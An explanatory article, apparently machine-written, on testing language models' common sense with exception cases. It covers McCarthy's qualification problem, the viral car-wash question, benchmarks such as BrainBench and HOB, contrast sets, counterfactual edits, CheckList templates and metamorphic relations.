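# Generating exception cases to test common sense: contrast sets, counterfactual edits and procedural test generators

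## Unstated preconditions and the limits of fixed question lists

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, common sense means the ordinary knowledge about objects, places and people that adults use without putting it into words. Much of it consists of rules that hold most of the time, such as that a short trip is easier on foot or that a boat takes people across a river. Each rule depends on preconditions, which are facts that must hold for an action or rule to work as expected. Speakers leave most preconditions unstated because they take them for granted. When a precondition does not hold, the rule fails, and that failure is an exception.

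Researchers use exceptions to test language models. A model that has learned the rule about short trips from its training text will do well on ordinary questions about short trips. An exception shows whether its answers also depend on the facts that make the rule work. Test builders write exceptions by hand, generate them with a program, or have a language model propose them. All three methods are difficult because nobody can list all the preconditions of even a simple action.

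### The qualification problem

In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy called this difficulty the qualification problem. He wanted programs to store everyday knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. A sentence about crossing a river by rowboat would have to require that the oars and rowlocks (the fittings that hold the oars) are present and unbroken, and that they match. However many requirements the writer adds, "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements not yet stated", and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply.

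The same paper describes a character McCarthy calls an "inventive dunce", who is given the puzzle of ferrying three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-person boat. The dunce proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream, since nobody said there wasn't one. If someone rules out bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter. After hearing the intended solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or lack oars. If someone rules out those problems too, the dunce objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. A person writing exception cases raises this kind of objection on purpose, and can always find another.

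Logicians distinguish the qualification problem from two related problems. The frame problem is how to state everything an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate rule for each fact. The ramification problem is how to work out all of an action's indirect consequences.

Nonmonotonic logic handles the qualification problem by letting a reasoner assume that nothing abnormal interferes unless the known facts imply otherwise. A new fact, such as a leak in the boat, can then cancel the conclusion that the boat is usable, whereas in classical logic adding facts never cancels a conclusion.

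This lets a reasoner act without a complete list, but it does not guarantee a correct result. As McCarthy noted, the conclusion is only as good as the reasoner's success in taking the relevant facts into account. A reasoner can also be too cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of a plan to get to the airport, which an earthquake, a meteor strike or a highway accident could disrupt. A sensible traveller ignores earthquakes and meteors, and often accidents too. A commonsense test therefore has to detect when a model gives weight to irrelevant preconditions as well as when it overlooks ones that matter.

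### The car-wash question

The problem became widely known in February 2026 through one question. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post on February 15 by a user named Kévin. He had tried four assistants, and all of them recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) lists them as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. The post soon reached Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments.

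*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to salience bias. The question includes an explicit distance, 50 meters, which favours the usual rule about short trips, but leaves out the precondition that overrides that rule.

Four days after the post, Felix Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reported a larger trial for Opper, a company whose software gives access to many models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Wunderlich then put the question to every model ten more times. Five models chose to drive every time, 15 did sometimes, and 33 never did. For comparison, the company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich had expected a far higher figure, which shows that people who write such questions can overestimate how obvious the answer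 is to others.

A model may answer wrongly even when it has the relevant fact. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the car wash question with a distance of 100 meters twenty times, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get clean if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. Jo concedes that the follow-up is a leading question, but it supplied no fact about cars or car washes that the model could not already produce. Jo connects the failure to the frame problem, in the broad sense of working out which unstated facts matter. In the narrower terms above, it is a qualification problem, because the errand can succeed only if the car is at the car wash.

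### What a fixed list measures

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), published in March 2026, contains 100 brainteasers in 20 categories of five, each built around one trap. The car-wash question is the model for the category "implicit physical constraint". In one item from that category, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 meters along the shore, and the owner can walk or sail there. Another category covers broken devices that a person would need in order to fix them. For example, someone with no internet connection wonders whether to search for troubleshooting steps online or phone the provider.

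Tang tested eight models from the Claude and GPT families. Overall accuracy ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The two hardest categories were implicit physical constraints and questions in which an observer cannot see the target from the assumed position, each with an average accuracy of 40.0% across the models. Questions about exponential growth were the easiest, at 95.0%.

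These numbers describe how eight models available in early 2026 did on a hundred questions. They are much weaker evidence about the categories. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model fit three runs, so a model's score in one category rests on 15 answers to five questions. For instance, extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score on implicit physical constraints by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7, which is two more correct answers out of 15 for GPT-5.4 and one fewer for Claude.

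Results also depend a good deal on the particular question. Every model failed the same three questions in every run, and every model always answered ten others correctly. The category of self-defeating actions contains questions of both sorts, so a different five questions could have given it a quite different score.

Tang also designed each question so that an average adult would answer it correctly within seconds, but ran no human baseline to check this. The 71.5% on the car-wash question is a reason to doubt it. Tang's answer to the boat question also depends on an unstated precondition, that the boat is fit to sail. Tang's correct answer is to sail, since the boat must be at the dock, but a boat in need of repair may not be fit to sail.

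### Why longer lists fall short

A fixed list covers only what its writers thought of. Tang drew the 20 categories from earlier benchmarks, online compilations of AI failures and some exploratory testing, so they largely follow failures that somebody had already seen. A model that handles exceptions to one type of precondition may still fail on another. Li and colleagues wrote a 500-prompt test that groups its items by the type of precondition involved. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was right 29% of the time on items where an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, and 96% of the time on items where some other condition of the action failed, such as driving on a flat tire. A list with only items of the second kind would have made this model look nearly faultless, however many it included.

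Questions published on the web with their answers can also end up in training data, so a later model's correct answer may be recall. This may well have happened with the car-wash question. In a later debate among models that Opper hosted, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 all chose to drive, while Grok 4.3 argued for walking. Either better reasoning or exposure to months of discussion of the question could explain that result. In another debate on Opper's site, one model supported driving by citing the 71.5% figure from the human trial. Its answer carried reference numbers, which suggests that it had looked the test up rather than memorised it, but in either case the answer is not reliable evidence of reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such contamination may have inflated some of their own accuracy figures. A builder can keep a list private, but then nobody outside can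 check the items.

A right answer to a single question does not show why the model gave it, even if the question is new. In Wunderlich's single-try run, Perplexity's model Sonar chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, the body replaces them with food, and the energy used to produce that food supposedly makes walking more polluting than driving. Wunderlich counted this answer as correct. On the ten further tries, Sonar produced the same argument but chose walking every time.

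Most cases are harder to catch than Sonar's. Li and colleagues point out that a model that tends to recommend driving will get the car-wash question right without considering where the car is. The tendency shows only when the errand changes, for example to buying a gift card at the car wash, where the right answer is to walk but the model still recommends driving. When Li and colleagues scored ten models on matched questions of this sort, the ranking changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite may be an example of this tendency. In Wunderlich's results, it chose to drive on all ten tries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer and larger model, did so on four. One question cannot show whether the smaller model's answers depend on the precondition or it just favours driving.

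### Vocabulary and order of work

An item is one test question with its correct answer, called the gold label. When a builder alters an item to make new ones, the original is called the pivot. For example, the car-wash question, with the gold label "drive", can be a pivot. Changing the errand from washing the car to buying a gift card yields a new item with the gold label "walk".

A generator is any procedure, program or model that produces items without a person writing each one. Its support is the set of all items it could produce. Suppose a program rewrites the car-wash question by drawing from 20 errands, each with its own destination, and 14 distances. Its support has 20 × 14 = 280 items. If no errand mentions opening hours, the program will never produce an item about a car wash that has closed for the day. Raising the number of distances to 1,000 would enlarge the support to 20,000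 items without adding a new kind of exception, so the size of the support does not show how varied the items are.

Each generated item also needs a gold label, which is supplied by an oracle. The oracle can be a rule, a simulator, a person or a model. For the program above, a rule might be enough, such as "drive if the errand needs the car or the distance exceeds two kilometers, otherwise walk". Such a rule is easy to apply and consistent, but it gives wrong labels when the answer depends on something its author forgot, such as whether the car starts.

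A generator can supply new items after old ones have leaked and produce matched items that differ in one relevant fact. It is much less clear whether a generator can go beyond what its designers thought of.

The builder of a test works through the steps in order, because an early mistake is hard to repair later. The builder first chooses which preconditions to break, then makes the items and checks that each altered item still has one defensible answer. When scoring, the builder has to separate answers that depend on the precondition from answers that happen to match the gold label. The scores then need interpretation, because a model can do worse on altered items for reasons that have little to do with common sense, such as clumsy wording. Finally, the builder estimates how many kinds of exception the test has missed.

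## Choosing which preconditions to break and editing items by hand

Someone who writes exception cases by hand starts with a rule and lists the facts that would defeat it, then edits an ordinary question so that one of those facts decides the answer. Researchers have tried several ways of making the list.

### Asking what would make a rule fail

For *PaCo*, Qasemi, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) took everyday statements from ConceptNet, a public database of 3.4 million assertions about ordinary concepts, and asked paid online crowd workers what makes each statement possible or impossible. For the statement that people use nets to catch fish, workers said that a large hole in the net, a lack of fish in the water or being in downtown Los Angeles would make it impossible. Qasemi and colleagues call such facts disabling preconditions, and they call facts that let the statement hold enabling preconditions.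 Each disabling fact corresponds to an ordinary precondition that has failed, such as the net being whole.

They asked for three answers of each type on 3,000 statements, and 12,400 answers survived the filtering. Some of the filters would help anyone who collects exceptions. A program removed answers containing negative words such as "not", which presumably kept workers from just denying the statement. Experts also sorted a sample of answers into informative ones, irrelevant ones and truisms, which are correct but would fit almost anything, such as that the object is broken or unavailable. The paper's own opening example, a broken glass that nobody can drink from, is a truism by that standard. Truisms are a problem because a test full of them would repeat one exception across hundreds of objects.

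The experts judged 93% of answers informative for statements about what things are for, against 70% for statements about causes and 61% for statements about what people want. The last two kinds of statement also took workers about 3.5 times as long, so rules about the use of objects are a sensible place to start. For some statements the workers began to repeat one another, which Qasemi and colleagues took as a sign that the list was nearly complete. But with only three answers of each type per statement, the repetition may just mean that several people thought of the most obvious failure.

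### Facts that rule out and facts that weaken

Some facts make a conclusion less likely without making it impossible. Rudinger and colleagues built a dataset around such facts in *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020). They called the task defeasible inference, meaning inference that new information can defeat. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise makes plausible, and a further sentence to be classified as a strengthener or a weakener of the hypothesis. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), the premise is that a group of people is sitting around a rectangular table, the hypothesis is that they are having a work meeting, and the weakener is that they are toddlers. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) extends the scheme to causal claims, with "supporters" that make a claim more credible and "defeaters" that make it less credible.

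Weakeners are as useful as disabling facts for listing candidate exceptions, and people may find them easier to supply. But they make it hard to assign a gold label. Rain is a reason not to walk to the shop, but plenty of people walk in the rain, so a question that depends on rain has no single right answer. If the footpath is under a meter of water, the answer is clear. Qasemi and colleagues restricted PaCo to facts that settle whether a statement holds, because a weakener leaves that open, as well as how much it weakens the statement.

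They also tested whether the two kinds of data are interchangeable. They trained the language model RoBERTa on two much larger collections of weakening and strengthening facts, one of them the 236,000 items from Rudinger and colleagues, and tested it on PaCo. It did more than 10% worse than the same model trained on PaCo. Part of that gap may come from phrasing, since training on PaCo also exposes the model to the way PaCo's workers write.

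### A grid of cues and preconditions

Crowd workers who are asked an open question supply whatever occurs to them, so a builder who wants even coverage needs a scheme that shows which kinds of exception are missing. Li and colleagues organised their 500-prompt test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), as a grid. One side has four cues that make the wrong action attractive: the place is close, the method is quick, the option is cheap, or the name of the place seems to match the need. The other side has five families of unstated requirement, which they call constraints. They found natural everyday scenarios for 15 of the 20 cells.

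| Family | What goes wrong | Example | Cues with natural scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | An object has to be at the destination | Walking to the car wash to have the car washed | Closeness, speed |
| Capability | The means cannot do the job | Carrying a sofa home on foot | Closeness, speed, cost |
| Validity | A condition of the action does not hold | Driving on a flat tire | Closeness, speed, cost |
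| Scope | The service does not offer it | Going to a gas station for a tire repair | Closeness, speed, cost, name |
| Procedural | The person has missed a step or a time window | Going to a store that has closed | Closeness, speed, cost |

The five empty cells reflect the authors' judgement about what sounds natural, and another writer might fill some of them. For example, the grid has no scenario that combines low cost with presence, but a car owner who mentions that walking saves fuel seems to fit. The families also overlap, since a car with a flat tire breaks a condition of driving and is also a means that cannot do the job. This overlap matters little when the grid is used to prompt ideas, but more when someone compares scores between families, because sorting the same items differently would change the scores.

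People who are asked an open question about what would stop McCarthy's rowboat from crossing will probably mention a leak or missing oars, both of which fall under validity. Going through the grid's other four families adds more exceptions: the boat is moored on the far bank, the load is too heavy for it, the ferryman does not carry livestock, or crossings stop at dusk. None of the five families clearly covers a boat that belongs to somebody else.

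The table also shows two ways to bring a precondition into play. The builder can state a fact that breaks it, such as a flat tire or a hole in the net, or choose a goal that one of the offered actions would defeat. In the car-wash question, walking fails only because it leaves the car at home, and nothing is wrong with the car, the road or the car wash. Items of this second kind contain no stated fault for the reader to react to.

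### Gaps in the data

After listing the preconditions, the builder can start editing items. Most later work follows the method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from a weakness in the usual procedure, in which researchers collect one large set of questions and split it at random into training and test sets.

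They explain the weakness with a toy picture. Each question is a point on a sheet of paper, coloured by its correct answer, and a winding line separates the two colours. If the people who wrote the questions had similar habits, the points leave large areas of the paper empty, and a straight line may separate the colours almost as well as the winding one. A model that has learned the straight line gets a high score because the test points have the same gaps as the training points. In a set of questions about short trips where every trip is to get coffee or bread, "walk if it is near" is such a straight line, and the car-wash question lies in a gap.

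Real datasets have such gaps. SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where it does. A model can exploit this pattern without understanding how the two sentences are related.

Filling every gap is impossible, so Gardner and colleagues fill in a small area around individual test questions. Given a pivot *x*, some measure of distance *d* between questions and a small number ε, the local decision boundary around the pivot is the set

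{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε},

which contains every question *x*′ closer to *x* than ε, together with its correct answer *y*′. A contrast set is any sample from this set, and the builder usually picks questions whose answer differs from the pivot's. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it answers every question in it correctly. Contrast consistency over a whole test is the percentage of sets on which the model manages this, and in their published figures the model must get the pivot right as well.

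Gardner and colleagues leave *d* undefined for text and rely on an expert to judge whether an edited question is close to the original but different in a way that matters. Counting changed words would be a poor substitute, because changing one word can either preserve the answer or reverse it.

HOB illustrates loose editing. In one of its scenarios, a person needs a car wash before a road trip tomorrow, and the car wash is five minutes from their apartment. In the rewritten version, the person is fetching a gift card from the counter for a friend's birthday. The edit changes the errand as intended, but it also removes the road trip and the apartment and adds a birthday. A model that answers the two versions differently could be responding to any of these changes. Li and colleagues audited 100 such pairs and found that the versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average. Only four pairs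 met the standard for minimal pairs that they later adopted. In a scenario they built to that standard, replacing "couch" with "lamp" changes the right way to get the item home.

### How to make the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend first writing a list of the abilities the dataset should test, then drawing pivots from the test questions and editing each one according to the list. For NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true, the editors changed "at least one dog" to "exactly one dog", changed dogs to cats, or replaced a photograph with a similar one from the web. For DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, they changed "shortest" to "longest" and swapped the dates of two events. MC-TACO is the most relevant to exceptions because it asks about ordinary durations and frequencies that the text does not give. One of its passages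 describes a man as a dissolute alcoholic, so "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. The editors gave him very healthy habits instead, which made that answer unlikely.

They advise a dataset's designers to edit it themselves rather than hire crowd workers. The designers know best what the questions should test, that knowledge is hard to put into instructions, and editing is a small part of the cost of a new dataset. This argument is reasonable for grammar or arithmetic but weaker for common sense, where designers can misjudge what other people find obvious, as Wunderlich did with the car-wash question. A sensible compromise is for the designers to write the edits and for outsiders to answer them.

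They also keep models out of the editing. An editor who sees a model's answers will drift towards edits that this model gets wrong, so the test ends up measuring one model's quirks. They accept trying a model on a few early edits to find out which abilities deserve attention, as long as this is separate from the real editing. For the same reason, they prefer contrast sets to be released with a new dataset, before any models have been trained on it. People who write car-wash questions in 2026 can hardly avoid being influenced by models, because they already know how models fail on such questions.

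Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. If a model rightly recommends driving to the car wash, an adversarial example might reword the question so that the model recommends walking, even though the car still needs washing. This shows that irrelevant wording affects the model's answer. A contrast set might instead change the errand to buying a gift card, which changes the correct answer. A model that still recommends driving has missed a relevant change.

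They advise that edited questions should call on the same abilities as the originals, because a contrast set should test the dataset's original purpose more thoroughly and not add new challenges. This advice is hard to reconcile with exception testing, since a builder who looks for unfamiliar exceptions is adding new challenges on purpose. A lower score on the edited items can then mean either that the model never learned the precondition or that it learned it and failed to apply it. The builder of an exception test should state which preconditions its pivots already involve.

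### Ten edited datasets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets and tested each with a model at or near the state of the art at the time. The scores in the table are all percentages, but they measure different things. Five rows give accuracy. DROP and Quoref allow partial credit for overlapping words, ROPES and MC-TACO require an exact match, and the parsing row gives the percentage of phrases attached correctly.

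| Dataset | Task | Edited items / sets | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Sentences about two photographs | 994 / 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film reviews | 488 / 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Order of events in news text | 401 / 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Grammatical parsing | 150 / 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
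| PERSPECTRUM | Arguments for or against a claim | 217 / 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Arithmetic over a paragraph | 947 / 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Working out whom a text refers to | 700 / 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new case | 974 / 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a paragraph | 339 / 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Ordinary durations and frequencies | 646 / 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

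The models behind these figures were small by present standards, and most were built on BERT or its relatives and trained separately for each dataset, so the figures are a poor guide to how a 2026 model would score. They still show that a model can get a respectable score on an ordinary test and do much worse on slightly changed versions of the same questions.

The edited items might have been harder or more carelessly written than the originals. To check, researchers who had not made the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions in each of four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. They conclude that people do about equally well on both versions, but that is generous for Quoref, where people lost nearly half as much as the model's 15.1 points. They did not check DROP, MC-TACO or the parsing data,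 where model scores fell the most.

Most hand edits took only one to three minutes, so a thousand items need between 17 and 50 hours. In NLVR2, changing a sentence took about 30 seconds and finding a new photograph about two minutes. Parsing items took much longer, at 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the change and the editor had to redo the grammatical annotation. Checking the edits adds to these times. Three people spent about 70 hours making and validating 588 edited film reviews, or about seven minutes each.

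The contrast sets paper recommends labelling each edit with its type from the start, so that scores can be broken down by type. On MATRES, the model was right on 66.5% of the edits that changed the order of events in the text and 60.0% of those that changed a word such as "before". The paper treats this as a real difference, but the groups had only about 200 and 100 edits, so chance alone could easily produce it. A builder who wants to compare five families of precondition needs several hundred items in each.

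### Why consistency falls as sets grow

The consistency figures are much lower than the accuracy figures partly because consistency requires a model to get every item in a set right. If a model gets each item right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every item right in 64% of two-item sets, 51% of three-item sets and 33% of five-item sets. Consistency therefore falls as sets grow, even if the model's ability stays the same.

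NLVR2 makes a good worked example. It has 994 edits in 479 sets, or about 2.1 edits a set, and the model must also get the pivot right. If its errors were independent, the expected consistency would be roughly

0.764 × 0.611^(994/479) ≈ 0.275,

or 27.5%, close to the 30.1% that Gardner and colleagues found. (Their appendix counts 983 edits instead of 994, which would move the estimate to 27.8%.) The calculation takes the accuracy on the whole original test as the accuracy on the pivots, and it treats every set as having the average size. The second simplification makes the estimate too low, because small sets raise the average by more than large sets lower it. If a little under half of the sets had one edit and the rest had three, independent errors would give 31.0%. The low consistency on NLVR2 therefore adds almost nothing to what the two accuracy figures already show.

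The same calculation overestimates consistency on the parsing data. Each set has one original sentence and one edit, and independent errors would give a consistency of 29.8%, but the parser reached only 17.3%. It had to decide, for instance, whether "with" belongs to "demanded" or to "talks" in "demanded talks with local US commanders" and in "demanded talks with great urgency". The three published figures imply that it got exactly one of the two sentences right in about 76% of the pairs. A parser produces this pattern when it attaches the phrase to the same word whatever the phrase contains, which is also the authors' explanation.

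On BoolQ, by contrast, the model got 59.0% of sets entirely right, while independent errors would give about 16.5% with 4.8 edits a set. Unequal set sizes could explain a few points of the gap, but most of it must come from errors clustering in particular sets. Such clustering is likely because all the questions in a BoolQ set concern the same paragraph.

Anyone who reports consistency should also give the set sizes and the accuracy on pivots and edits. Without these figures, comparing consistency between tests with different set sizes is not meaningful.

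### Changing the text and keeping the cue

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, developed a similar editing procedure for crowd workers. They gave each worker a text, its current label and a different target label, and told the worker to revise the text to fit the target label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2021), the last instruction prohibits any edit that the new label does not require.

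Gardner and colleagues later edited the same film reviews themselves, and they reversed the sentiment of one by changing only a few words. They replaced "extremely tolerant" with "extremely amused" and "quite sick" with "quite happy", but kept the viewer's high hopes for the film and the mention of a bad newspaper review.

Kaushik and colleagues meant their edits mainly as training data, and they found that classifiers trained on originals and edits together relied less on incidental features such as mentions of genre. Their most useful result for a test builder is that changing the first sentence of an SNLI pair (the premise) lowered a model's accuracy more than changing the second (the hypothesis). Workers revised the pairs by changing only one of the two sentences. A model trained on 500,000 original pairs got 90.4% of the original test items right. Kaushik and colleagues report that its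 accuracy was 74.3% when the hypothesis had changed and 54.3% when the premise had.

A likely explanation is that the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. A simple model that never saw the premises got 69% of SNLI right. When an editor changes the premise, the same hypothesis appears once with each label, so its wording no longer helps the model guess. If the editor changes the hypothesis instead, the new wording may well be typical of the new label. The edit should therefore leave unchanged whatever the builder suspects the model relies on. In the car-wash question that is the short distance, so only the errand should change, and the distance and the choice between walking and driving should stay word for word.

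### Edits to instructions and scenes

The method also works outside text. *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* (Anwar, Gupta and Thomason, 2025) applies it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Each test item consists of an instruction, a physical scene and the correct behaviour. The experimenter can edit either the instruction or the scene, and either edit can change the correct behaviour or leave it the same, which gives four types of edit.

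In a simulation where a robot arm pushes blocks around a table, the most informative edit reversed the direction in the instruction. When told to push a block left instead of right, the robot still pushed it right. Changing the block's starting position did little harm to the robot's performance. The robot had apparently learned which direction usually goes with which scene.

Anwar and colleagues then ran a wheeled robot in a mock studio apartment, with five furniture arrangements and four edits of each. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered the robot's performance more than giving it a different final goal. On one route past a lamp and some plants to a bookshelf, its average progress fell from 100% to 33% after a rewording. Each item was run only three times, which gives 15 runs for each type of edit, so the ranking of the edits could easily change. The results are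 still a reason to include some edits that should not change the correct behaviour. If the experimenters had used only edits that did change it, they would have missed the robot's sensitivity to wording. In a different test, they might have mistaken that sensitivity for a failure to understand the change.

Small edits save labour when someone has to move furniture. A fresh arrangement required moving objects 8.8 meters on average, whereas all four edits of an existing arrangement together took about one meter. In the simulation, moving objects the same total distance allowed either 250 fresh trials or about 380 trials with edits, and the average score stayed close to that of the full test. This held only for a mixture of edits. Editing only the instructions underestimated the robot's performance, and editing only the scenes overestimated it.

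Most of these edits change a goal or a position without breaking a precondition. The edit closest to an exception places an object in the robot's path, so the usual route no longer works. Anwar and colleagues also assume that the original test items represent the situations of interest, and make no claim about situations beyond them.

### What a perfect score leaves open

The main limit of contrast sets, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, is that they have only "negative predictive power". They can reveal that a model gets the area around a pivot wrong, but cannot confirm that it gets the area right. One wrong answer to a valid item establishes a failure, but a model that answers every item correctly may still fail on other questions near the pivot, because the editors have written only a few of them.

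Suppose an editor writes three variants of the car-wash question. In one the errand is to get a gift card, in another the car is already at the car wash, and in the third the owner wants to ask about prices. A model that answers all four questions correctly has shown that it tracks where the car is and whether the errand needs it. It may still recommend driving when the battery is dead. A fourth variant could cover the battery, but, as with McCarthy's rowboat, there would always be another precondition to add. Gardner and colleagues describe a model's score on expert-made contrast sets as an upper bound on how well it matches the correct answers near the pivots. They point out that scores on ordinary test sets are also only upper bounds, and that gaps in the data can inflate those scores as well.

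## Generating items from templates, rules and simulated worlds

A person who edits questions by hand has to decide the gold label of every variant. A program can produce thousands of variants, but only if it can also compute their labels. In the methods below, a rule or a simulation supplies the labels, so nobody has to judge each item, but a mistake in the rule affects every item that depends on it.

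### Templates and CheckList

The simplest generator is a template, a sentence with slots to fill. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a testing method and tool that relies heavily on templates. One template has slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and it produces every combination of the listed words, including "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". All of these express a negative opinion, so the writer labels the template once. A language model can suggest more words for a slot, but a person has to sort them. For the verb in a sentence about a flight, the suggestions included both "enjoyed" and "regret".

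CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known labels, like the sentences above. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the place name in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional expectation tests don't need a label for the original tweet. Ribeiro and colleagues ran all three types on commercial sentiment services in late 2019, and Google's service failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

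Templates can expose weaknesses that ordinary test sentences miss. The language model BERT, trained on film reviews, correctly classified the sentiment of 91.5% of ordinary review sentences that contained a negation. It failed on 84.8% of templated ones such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." However, a high failure rate can have other causes. The same model failed on 98.4% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", where the correct label is neutral. Its training data had only positive and negative labels, so this result is little evidence of how well it handles negation.

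Templates reduce the effort needed to write each item, but people still have to think of what to test. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. A third got no guidance, a third got a list of language abilities to consider, and a third got both the list and the template tool. The table gives averages per person, and "serious" means that the participant rated the bug at least 3 out of 5.

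| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list more than doubled the number of bugs found. The templates multiplied the items per test by forty, but the average number of bugs found rose only from 5.5 to 6.2, and with six people in a group that difference could be chance. For exception tests, a scheme such as Li and colleagues' grid of cues and preconditions probably matters more than the software that fills in the sentences.

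In one session, Microsoft's sentiment team proposed something close to an exception test, using sentences of the form "There was no ...", which are complaints only if people expect the missing thing. "There was no air conditioning" is a complaint about a hotel, but "There was no mold" is not. The label depends on what goes into the slot, so someone has to check each word in the list.

### A generator with sixteen situations

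All three test types follow from any generator that stores its facts separately. Take the car-wash question and four yes-or-no facts:

1. The errand is to have the car washed. (If not, it is to buy a gift card.)
2. The car is at home. (If not, it is already at the car wash.)
3. Customers have to bring their cars in. (If not, the staff fetch cars from nearby homes.)
4. The car wash is 50 meters away. (If not, it is 150 meters away.)

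Under the labelling rule, the owner has to drive if facts 1, 2 and 3 all hold, and can walk otherwise. When all four facts hold, the program prints: "I'm at home and want to have my car washed. The car is in my driveway. The car wash is 50 meters away, and customers have to bring their cars in. Can I walk there, or do I have to drive?" The original question was whether to walk or drive, but the rule determines only whether driving is necessary. If the staff fetch cars, some owners would still drive to save time, so the original wording would have no single right answer.

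Four facts give 2⁴ = 16 situations, each of which can serve as a minimum functionality test. The label is "drive" in only two, where facts 1 to 3 hold and the distance is either 50 or 150 meters. Each situation differs from four others in exactly one fact, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 single-fact edits, counting each pair once. Making any one of facts 1 to 3 false in a "drive" situation changes the label, so 2 × 3 = 6 edits flip the label and the other 26 must leave it unchanged.

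| Edit | Number | Right answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of facts 1–3 changes while the other two hold | 6 | Flips | The car is at home and customers bring cars in; the errand changes from a wash to a gift card |
| One of facts 1–3 changes while another of them already fails | 18 | Stays "walk" | The errand is a gift card; the car moves from the driveway to the car wash |
| The distance changes | 8 | Stays the same | The errand is a wash; 50 meters becomes 150 |

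The six flips become directional expectation tests, and the other 26 become invariance tests. The 18 in the middle row are the hardest to think of by hand. Each changes a fact that sounds important, and would matter in another situation, but has no effect here.

A model that always answers "walk" is right in 14 of the 16 situations (87.5%) and passes all 26 invariance tests, but it fails all six directional tests. Random sampling makes this problem worse as the generator grows, because edits that flip the answer become rarer. With *n* facts, of which *k* must hold together, there are *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ edits, and *k* · 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them flip the answer. If three of ten facts decide the answer, that is 384 of 5,120 edits, or 7.5%, so the builder has to sample flips deliberately.

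This generator is also flawed because it states every fact. When people ask the car-wash question, they do not mention that the car is at home or that customers bring their cars in. To test unstated preconditions, the program should mention facts 2 and 3 only when they are false. The pivot is then short, and the variants add a sentence such as "My car is already there." But every added sentence goes with the answer "walk", so a model could score well by treating any extra detail as a sign that the usual answer is wrong. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to some items, such as "My car is blue", removes that cue.

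### Relations between answers

Software engineers had invariance and directional tests long before CheckList. They call the underlying rules metamorphic relations. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online posting of a 1998 report that introduced the method, presents it as a way to test programs when no oracle is available. A metamorphic relation connects several inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ to the outputs of the system *f*:

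R_in(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ R_out(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

If the inputs are related by R_in, the outputs must be related by R_out. For the distance edits above, R_in is "the two questions differ only in the distance" and R_out is "the two answers are the same". The program can check this without having the right answer to either question.

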